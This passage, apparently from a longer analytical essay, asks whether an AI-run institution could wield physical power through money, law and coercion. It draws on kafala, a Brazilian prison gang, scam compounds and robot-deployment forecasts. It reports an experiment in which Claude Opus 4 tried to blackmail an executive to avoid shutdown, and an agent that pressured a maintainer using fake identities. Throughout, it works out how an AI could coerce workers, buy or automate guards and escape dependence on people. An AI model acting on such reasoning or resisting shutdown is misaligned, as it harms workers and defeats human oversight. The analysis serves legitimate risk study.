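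Sponsors in Saudi Arabia have been able to file absconding reports online. An AI that managed a company's personnel records could file one as easily as it could order steel, and the police would enforce the report. Kafala, the sponsorship system, is therefore probably the best existing model for how an AI-run company could coerce people lawfully. It resembles the prosecutions based on Horizon's accounts, except that the sponsor doesn't have to accuse the worker of theft.

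Britain used criminal law against its own workers in much the same way. Until 1875, an employee who left before his contract ended could go to prison under the Master and Servant Acts. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that employers prosecuted more workers when demand for labour rose. After Parliament repealed the penalties, wages rose more in places where prosecutions had been common. Employers had apparently used the threat of imprisonment by the state to avoid paying the market wage.

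The Gulf states have loosened kafala in recent years, though unevenly:

- **Qatar** abolished exit permits for most workers between 2018 and 2020. In 2020 it also let them change jobs without their employer's consent.
- **Saudi Arabia** made it easier for many private-sector workers to change jobs and travel from March 2021, but left out domestic workers, who are among the easiest to isolate.
- **Kuwait** moved the other way. Since July 2025, migrants in private companies have needed an exit permit that their employer approves.

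Human rights groups have reported that, despite legal reform, some employers in Qatar still obstruct workers who try to leave, for example by cancelling their residence permits or accusing them of absconding. An official who accepts a false report of absconding gives the employer back much of the power that the reform took away.

There is good evidence that changing the rules changes the employer's power. In 2011 the United Arab Emirates let migrants move to a new employer at the end of their contract without the old one's permission. In *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that the earnings of migrants already in the country rose, and that more of them stayed with their firm because fewer left the country. A company that relied on sponsorship to keep its staff could therefore lose that power through a change in the regulations,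 even if its managers, software and bank balance stayed the same.

### A gang that governs from prison

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares an AI with crime bosses, and the leaders of Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) fit that comparison more closely. Inmates founded the gang in a São Paulo prison in 1993, and by 2018 it had about 29,000 members. Its leaders are mostly in prison, yet they direct people outside whom they can't physically reach.

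Lessing and Denyer Willis (2019), in *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, analysed computer files and a handwritten notebook that police had seized from the gang's bookkeeper and disciplinarian in 2012. The records cover about a year in the interior of São Paulo state, during which the gang gave crack and cocaine on credit to about 500 dealers in 89 municipalities. It bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilo and charged dealers 8,500, so it could lose 23.5% of what they owed and still cover the cost of the drugs. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that dealers failed to repay between 14 and 27% of their debts, and most of their estimates are below the break-even point.

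The gang collected these debts with very little recorded violence. Of 203 punishments in the files, only one, an execution, was physical. Most of the others were suspensions lasting 15 to 20 days. The gang suspended members with overdue debts for 15 days the first time and 90 days the second, and expelled them the third time.

A two-week suspension can worry a drug dealer because he may well go to prison one day. The PCC runs more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state, which are crowded and dangerous, and an inmate who has fallen out with it loses its protection and help. Suppose a dealer owes $2,000 and thinks losing this protection would be as bad as losing $10,000. If he expects a 30% chance of prison, his expected loss from keeping the money is $3,000, so he pays. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is only $1,000, and he is better off keeping the money. A police crackdown on dealers therefore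 increases the PCC's hold over those still free.

The leaders of the Mexican Mafia, a US prison gang, rely on the same expectation. David Skarbek's *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011) describes how, from prison, they extort drug dealers on the streets of Los Angeles.

A dealer who never went to prison would still suffer from a bad record. The PCC keeps standard files on its members that include their past punishments, and officials in other states can ask for these files. One imprisoned member told Lessing that new arrivals report their own debts and punishments, because hiding them would make things worse when somebody checked. Of 63 members the gang had expelled over debts, 27 had fled their home towns.

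Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that these mild punishments work because members think the system is fair. Dealers who have had bad luck can negotiate more time to pay, serious cases go before a kind of jury, and expulsions need approval from higher up. Members who trust the verdicts are more willing to shun the people found guilty. Other researchers disagree about how much this fairness matters, with some attributing the PCC's authority to shared norms and others emphasising fear.

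The files can't settle that dispute because they cover one region for one year, and the gang may have recorded some violence elsewhere or not at all. The gang killed its rivals to take over the prisons, and in 2006 it brought São Paulo to a standstill for four days with coordinated attacks and riots in more than 90 prisons. With that reputation, it may not need to mention violence when it writes to debtors about late payments.

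The PCC is good evidence that a group can direct people at a distance with messages, records and small punishments. Much of this is clerical work that an AI could do better. But the gang's leaders are powerless only outside prison. Inside, they have thousands of members to act for them, and their debtors will eventually arrive there. An AI has no such place, and the nearest equivalent would be control of something people expect to need later. If one AI-run company managed most of the flats in a city, a tenant might pay a disputed bill to avoid trouble finding his next home. The company could turn down his application without guards, but it would need them to remove him from a flat he already occupied.

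### Threats an AI could make

An AI could threaten people with information, debt or the law. Information is the easiest to use because the AI can send the damaging email itself. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave language models access to the emails of a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. No real person received these threats, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have given in. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

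An AI that threatens to reveal a secret depends on other people to make the threat matter. If it exposes a worker's affair, the damage depends on what his wife and employer do about it. Blackmail might get one useful signature from a bank manager, but it couldn't staff a hospital for a year, because the AI would need a secret about each worker and would have nothing left to threaten a worker with once it had revealed his.

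A debt can last much longer than a secret, as the Nepali labourer's does. If a court can order deductions from his wages, collecting the debt may not require physical force, because his employer's payroll department makes the deductions automatically. But if he has no wages and refuses to hand over his car, somebody has to take it. A threat to report him to the immigration authorities likewise works only if he believes an officer will come.

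An openly AI-run company could call on officials to carry out such threats, but not if it locked workers in. Holding someone captive is a crime almost everywhere, so courts wouldn't enforce the company's contracts and its bank would have good reason to close its account. The compounds can do without courts because they operate where they can buy protection, and they move much of their money through cryptocurrency. Authorities can sometimes seize that money too, as the US did in October 2025 when it took about $14 billion in bitcoin in a case against the head of a Cambodian company.

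### Who guards the guards?

Hiring guards greatly reduces the number of people who have to be willing. If 50 guards can hold 1,000 workers, an employer that almost everyone refuses to work for has to persuade only 50 people. At $3,000 a month each, the guards cost $150 a month per worker, and doubling their pay adds only $150 more. An AI with plenty of money and no reputation to protect could probably find 50 willing guards in many parts of the world.

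Guards can also be bribed to let people out. Families of people in the compounds have paid ransoms of tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose a family offers a guard $20,000 to leave a gate unlocked, and he has a 50% chance of being caught and losing his job. If he cares only about money, he will refuse only if the job is worth at least $40,000 more to him than his next best alternative. An AI has an advantage here over a human boss, who has to sleep. By watching every gate through cameras, it might raise the chance of catching the guard to 90%, which would lower that amount to about $22,000.

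Cameras are much less useful if all 50 guards decide to keep the ransom money or the compound for themselves, because nobody is left to take away their keys. Guards could stay loyal to an AI, as they do to a human boss, out of habit and because they expect each other to obey. But guards in an illegal compound have no court or sergeant above them to keep that expectation stable.

Coercing the guards wouldn't help much either. In *The economics of child soldiering*, Blattman (2010) summarises a theory he developed with Bernd Beber of why some armed groups force people to fight and others reward them. Capable recruits have good alternatives and will run away if coerced, so threats mostly work on people who are easier to trick or frighten. An AI that forced people to be guards would therefore tend to keep the least capable ones, and it would need other guards to stop the rest from leaving with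 their weapons.

The compounds in Myanmar show what can happen when guards have interests of their own. In February 2025, after Thailand cut off electricity and fuel to the border area and China pressed for action, the militias that protected the compounds helped empty them. About 7,000 people came out in a little over two weeks. The bosses had paid for protection, but the militias kept control of the weapons and the territory. However, OHCHR relays observers' complaints that scam centres often reopen or move after a raid and quickly replace lost workers.

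## What money and law replace and what they still depend on

The bosses of the Myanmar compounds paid others for protection, and an AI-run institution that relies on indirect command likewise pays others for physical capability. Whether paying for that capability can replace owning it depends on what counts as a replacement.

### When one thing substitutes for another

One input *substitutes* for another if using more of the first and less of the second can give the same result. A farmer with fewer labourers can bring in the same harvest with a bigger tractor, so tractors substitute for labourers up to a point. Flour doesn't substitute for an oven, because a baker without an oven can't make bread however much flour is available.

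An AI-run water company that owns no robots can make up for the lack by paying technicians. Suppose a pump fails and the repair takes ten hours of work on site. At $100 an hour, the full repair costs $1,000, and $500 would pay for only half of it. A larger budget might bring a better technician who needs only six hours, or one who will come at night.

Now suppose the local technicians will work only four hours in total for this company, whatever it pays. The company then gets the same four hours with a budget of $2,000 as with $400. No amount of money would finish the job, but six hours of work by a capable robot would.

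More generally, the job gets done only if

*R* + min(*B*/*w*, *A*) ≥ *N*

where *N* is the hours the job takes, *R* the hours the company's own robots can supply, *B* its budget, *w* the hourly wage, and *A* the most hours people will supply at any wage. If *R* is zero, money is a good substitute for robots as long as *A* is at least *N*, and useless for closing the gap once *A* falls below it.

Law can raise *A*. For example, an emergency order might oblige a technician to report for work if somebody would enforce it. But the order can't turn a clerk into a technician within days. Money and law direct physical capability that people already have. Given several years, an institution can pay for apprenticeships or order robots, but it still depends on people to teach the apprentices and build the robots.

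Whether money and contracts can substitute for physical capability also depends on whether we consider one institution or all of them together. For the water company, a technician who is always available is nearly as good as a robot, and may be cheaper. But the town as a whole has not replaced any human labor, since a person still spent ten hours mending the pump.

### How long AI will need human hands

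Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI systems could keep themselves running without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

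Lee bases his forecast largely on what happened to simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote an article suggesting they would soon be everywhere. Starship is much bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after the first fully capable humanoid prototype to reach 100 million or a billion humanoid robots.

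Cotra thinks robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software isn't good enough. If so, better AI would make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be uneconomic even with excellent software.

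They also disagree about *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee isn't sure how profitable it is, since a factory might not make chips much faster without its staff. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, which chip companies can't do fast enough to meet demand.

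Lee's examples are good evidence that machines spread slowly when ordinary companies develop them with ordinary engineers, but weaker evidence about a world with the much more capable AI that Cotra's forecast assumes. Cotra also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research and produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably figure something out, but thinks a new technology of this kind could take decades.

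### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI with no robots but plenty of willing people could direct their movements. Cotra asks Lee about a world in which people doing unskilled physical work wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doesn't think people would put up with it, or at least he hopes they wouldn't.

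Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could sustain a large AI population if millions of robots did nearly everything else. Lee thinks it would take far more people and suggests tens of millions, though he isn't confident of the number. He reasons that the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and its machines can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%. The same goes for telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces.

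What money can do depends heavily on how many human helpers an AI needs. At $1 million a year each, 1,000 helpers would cost $1 billion a year, which a large company could afford. Twenty million would cost $20 trillion, about two thirds of what the United States produces in a year. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She points out that a small number of defectors or coerced people becomes a serious concern once AI needs only thousands or hundreds.

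*The industrial explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages of very fast industrial growth. The first is AI-directed human labour, the second is robot factories that can build more robots, and the third is nanotechnology. Human labour comes first because directing it requires only better thinking from AI, whereas the robots still have to be designed and built.

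The mechanism has three parts:

- AI instruction brings the average manual worker closer to the standard of the best.
- AI management brings the average firm closer to the best firms.
- People whose desk jobs AI has taken move into physical work.

Hadshar and Davidson base their estimate for individual workers on studies of how much performance varies within mostly manual jobs. If performance is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 740, produces 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in another. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying a gain of about 2 from workers by 3 from firms gives 6, and adding more workers brings the total to roughly 10. *The industrial explosion* suggests that physical output could grow tenfold in this way "within a few years".

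This estimate assumes that instructions can pass on what makes the best workers good. That seems reasonable for knowing which valve to close first, but less so for strength or care. Instructions through an earpiece also can't easily teach a novice how a bolt feels just before the thread strips. David Manheim, commenting on the work, argued that worker quality has fat tails, which would make a normal distribution a poor guide to the best workers. In one study that Hadshar and Davidson cite, a worker three standard deviations up is worth 25 times the median. The tenfold figure could therefore be much too low, or much too high if an AI can't pass on the best workers' advantage.

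Other readers thought the later stages could go faster than the paper allows, because superintelligent AI might find better ways to develop technology. Lee's objection matters more for the first stage, which depends entirely on people agreeing to take part. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that the gain might reduce freedom, and that regulation and people's ability to adapt could slow it.

They also mention in a footnote that AI direction could make workers easier to substitute for one another, which could make refusing to work much less effective. Suppose a town has 20 pump technicians and 18 of them refuse to work for the AI-run water company, leaving two. If the AI could talk any of 2,000 healthy adults through a pump repair, the same 90% refusal rate would leave 200. The company would still need people to do the physical work, but the technicians would lose the advantage of being the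 only ones who know how to fix a pump.

### What humanoid robots can do in 2026

Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts global shipments at over 22,000, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts them at about 19,100. An industry report described in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) claims over 40,000 for China alone. The sources may define a humanoid differently, and Global Times is a state-run newspaper that tends to favour flattering figures. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

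Most of these robots don't do the work that an AI-run institution would otherwise hire people for. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 19% worked as guides or in similar services. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%, but "commercial" could include entertainment, such as dancing at a theme park. IT Home reports that in the third quarter, factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids could do the job.

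Figures from the research firm Interact Analysis show a similar gap between production and use in 2025. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited*, reports that manufacturers made over 20,000 humanoids that year, but only about 10% went into real-world use, mostly in small trials. Government subsidies and investors with ties to the robot makers drove many of these trials. Wang expects large-scale commercial use only after 2032.

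Robots that don't look like people are far more common. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Specialised machines are also taking on some awkward jobs. An engineer at the Chinese company Robot++ told Global Times that its wall-climbing robots can grind and inspect a large spherical tank in four days, compared with 15 days to a month for workers on scaffolding. He was promoting his own product, but it is the kind of machine Lee expects to succeed. Lee thinks cheap, specialised robots will do most of a job while a person carries the parts over, unloads the lorry or repairs the robot.

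Lee would therefore take rapid growth in humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 in 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, manufacturers would have made about 100 million by the end of 2036, which roughly matches Cotra's ten years. Nearly all of them would still be working if the robots lasted a decade, but only about a million would be working at any one time if each lasted a week. Growth in shipments is weak evidence of self-sufficiency unless the robots also last, or other robots can repair them.

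### Does being needed give people influence?

In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Fernando Borretti argues that if AI needs people for another ten or fifty years, they may be able to use that need to influence what it does. Lorry drivers can strike, factory workers can sabotage machines, and the police can stand back while a protest brings down the government. According to Borretti, a group has power if it can coordinate and can either use violence or withhold work, though a strike by every podcaster in the world would achieve nothing. In France, where services make up about 80% of the economy, workers in the other 20% can still paralyse the country, and he thinks office workers benefit politically from drivers' and dockers' ability to do so.

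But Borretti's formula also shows why being needed isn't enough to give workers a say in how they are governed. Medieval peasants grew the food, but they were poor, scattered and mostly illiterate, so they struggled to act together. Soviet workers could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored what they said to each other. Both groups had little say in government even though their work was indispensable. An AI-run institution that monitored its workers' messages could put them in a similar position even if it owned no robots.

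Workers whom an institution needs therefore keep their influence only if they can stop work together and hold out for longer than the institution can, and if it can't replace them. A successful strike must also change the decisions they care about. Miners at an AI-run pit might win a 20% pay rise while the AI kept digging towards their village. A second strike, over the digging, might fail because the company might be able to afford the higher wages but not the loss of the coal.

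Anyone who argues that money and legal authority can substitute for physical capability has to show that an institution can get work from people for years while ignoring what they want. Serfdom and *kafala* show that this is possible. It is harder to show that it would be normal where workers can quit, vote and sue, because such workers have often used their importance to employers and governments to win rights. The strongest argument that AI would change this is that it makes workers cheaper to replace and monitor. It is uncertain how much cheaper, and how workers would react to being watched so closely.

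A related dispute is whether people who keep their formal authority also keep their influence after institutions stop needing their work. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose theirs. But he doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would, unless the AI systems were misaligned, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Otherwise, he argues, these people could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen to them and change course in time.

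Jan Kulveit replied by asking why formal power should remain real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, descends from customs services dating from around the thirteenth century. At first the king had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the revenue. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say over what they collect or how it is spent. Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control a large state or company, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them.

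Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the comparison may fit a violent AI takeover better than a gradual one. The objection is a good one, but the history also helps explain when being needed gives people influence. English kings needed taxpayers' money, and Parliament let at least the richer taxpayers refuse together and demand something in return. Peasants were just as necessary but had no such assembly. For most workers, the closest equivalent is a union, and an AI-run company whose employees have no union can deal with each of them separately.

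### Why a few guards could matter more than many workers

A bricklaying robot replaces some of the work of bricklayers, but a machine that guards a gate can replace someone whose refusal might have freed everybody behind it. In the earlier example, 50 guards held 1,000 workers. At that ratio, 50,000 machines could guard a million people. On a production line, the same machines might replace 50,000 workers if each did one person's job.

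This comparison assumes machines that can guard people reliably, which a humanoid robot that dances at a theme park can't do. But guarding may be easier to automate than a trade such as plumbing. A plumber has to deal with whatever is behind the wall, while a guard mostly has to notice people and stop them, which doors, fences and armed drones can help do without dexterous hands. Much of the guarding could therefore be automated while people still did most of the production.

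If the guards at the gate were machines that reliably followed the AI's orders, nobody would have to compel them, so the AI would not need further enforcers behind them. People could then remain essential to production while losing most of their ability to withhold their labor. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a similar change in armies, because an automated economy would need ever fewer soldiers to use the weapons it built.

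Machines that replaced human guards would still depend on people to repair them, and whoever makes their software might be able to switch them off. These technicians would have some of the power that the guards had, though there may be fewer technicians than guards, and they may work in another country and never see the workers being guarded. Replacing the guards with machines also wouldn't make coerced workers any more careful.

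An AI with 50 armed machines has physical capability, even if it gets all its other work done with wages and contracts. If it can't win a contested operation without those machines, money and law have not substituted for physical capability where it mattered most.

### Paying people to build their replacements

An AI that starts with only a budget can buy physical capability later. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Such robots don't exist yet, and today's humanoids can't replace a typical worker.

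Even much worse robots could save a company enough money to buy more of them. Suppose an AI-run company has 1,000 workers who each cost it $60,000 a year, and it budgets $3 million a year for robots that cost $30,000 each. Each robot does half of one worker's job and costs $15,000 a year to run, so it saves the company $15,000 a year. If the company also spends all the savings on robots, it has 100 in the first year, 250 in the second and 475 in the third. By the sixth year it has over 2,000, enough to replace the whole workforce. If each robot did a full job and cost nothing to run, the company would reach that point in the third year.

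These calculations assume that robots can do every part of the work, which Lee doubts. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose other tasks had been automated could do the remaining one. But workers could still lose influence. At the company in the example, the remaining tasks would occupy 50 people. As a group they would be essential, because all production would stop if they did. But another 950 people would have recently lost their jobs there, and many could probably do the same work, especially with guidance from an AI.

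People would probably be in a much stronger position while the robots were still being built. Binder argues that sufficiently capable AI would set off an investment boom, with companies competing for machinery and construction workers, and that more people might work in factories for a while. His calculations suggest that the economy's total output would at first take several years to double, although a fully automated economy could later double it roughly every year. During those first years, an AI-run company would need electricians to wire its robot factory and might have to pay them more than they had ever earned.

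The electricians could use that position to demand a say in what the factory made and who controlled it. They would have to make the demand together, and early enough that refusing to work would delay the factory.
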